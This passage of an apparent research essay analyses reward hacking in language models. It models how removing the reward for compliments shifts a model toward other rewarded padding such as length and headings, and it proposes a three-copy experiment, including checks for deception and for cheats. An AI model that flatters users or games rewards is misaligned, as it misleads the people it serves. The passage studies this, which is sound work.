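where *p*ᵢ is how often it chooses the option, *r*ᵢ is the reward and *r̄* is the average reward. While all three earn 1 point, the average is also 1 and nothing changes. If the designer stops paying for compliments, the average falls to 0.5. The changes are then 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25 for compliments, 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 for length and 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10 for headings. Length and headings increase although they earn no more than before.

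The calculation treats the three options as separate, but in a real model they share weights, so training against compliments might also weaken the other two. That would counteract the increase from competition, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

### An experiment that would test the parallel

A researcher could train a model with this flawed program until it regularly used compliments, length and headings. She would also record how often it did something that resembles complimenting but has never earned points, such as apologizing to the user. She would then continue training three copies of the model. The first would keep the original rewards. For the second, compliments would stop earning points. For the third, compliments would stop earning points and a short, correct answer would earn more than any kind of padding.

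The copy that only loses its reward for compliments can distinguish three possibilities.

| What links the behaviors | Length and headings, still rewarded | Apologies, never rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward | Increase | Little change |
| Similar form | Little change | Decrease |
| A general tendency to please the user | Decrease | Decrease |

If the behaviors are linked through reward, length and headings should decrease in the copy that has an alternative that earns more reward. This would parallel the decline in the adolescent boy's kicking and self-hitting once he could ask for a break. Restoring the reward for compliments afterward would add a reversal, and repeating the training from several random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance.

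The researcher should then stop training the copies and ask them questions on subjects outside the training, without rewarding any answer. If these answers have also become longer and gained more headings, the effect of losing one reward has spread to new situations. Counting instances of deception and hostility as well would show whether a change among harmless habits also leads to harmful behavior.

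*Countdown-Code* already measures real success separately from the reward, so it would be convenient for running a version of this experiment with cheats instead of padding. Either version would be more informative about reward hacking than about insecure code, because a model that learned a habit by copying examples has no reward that it could get another way.
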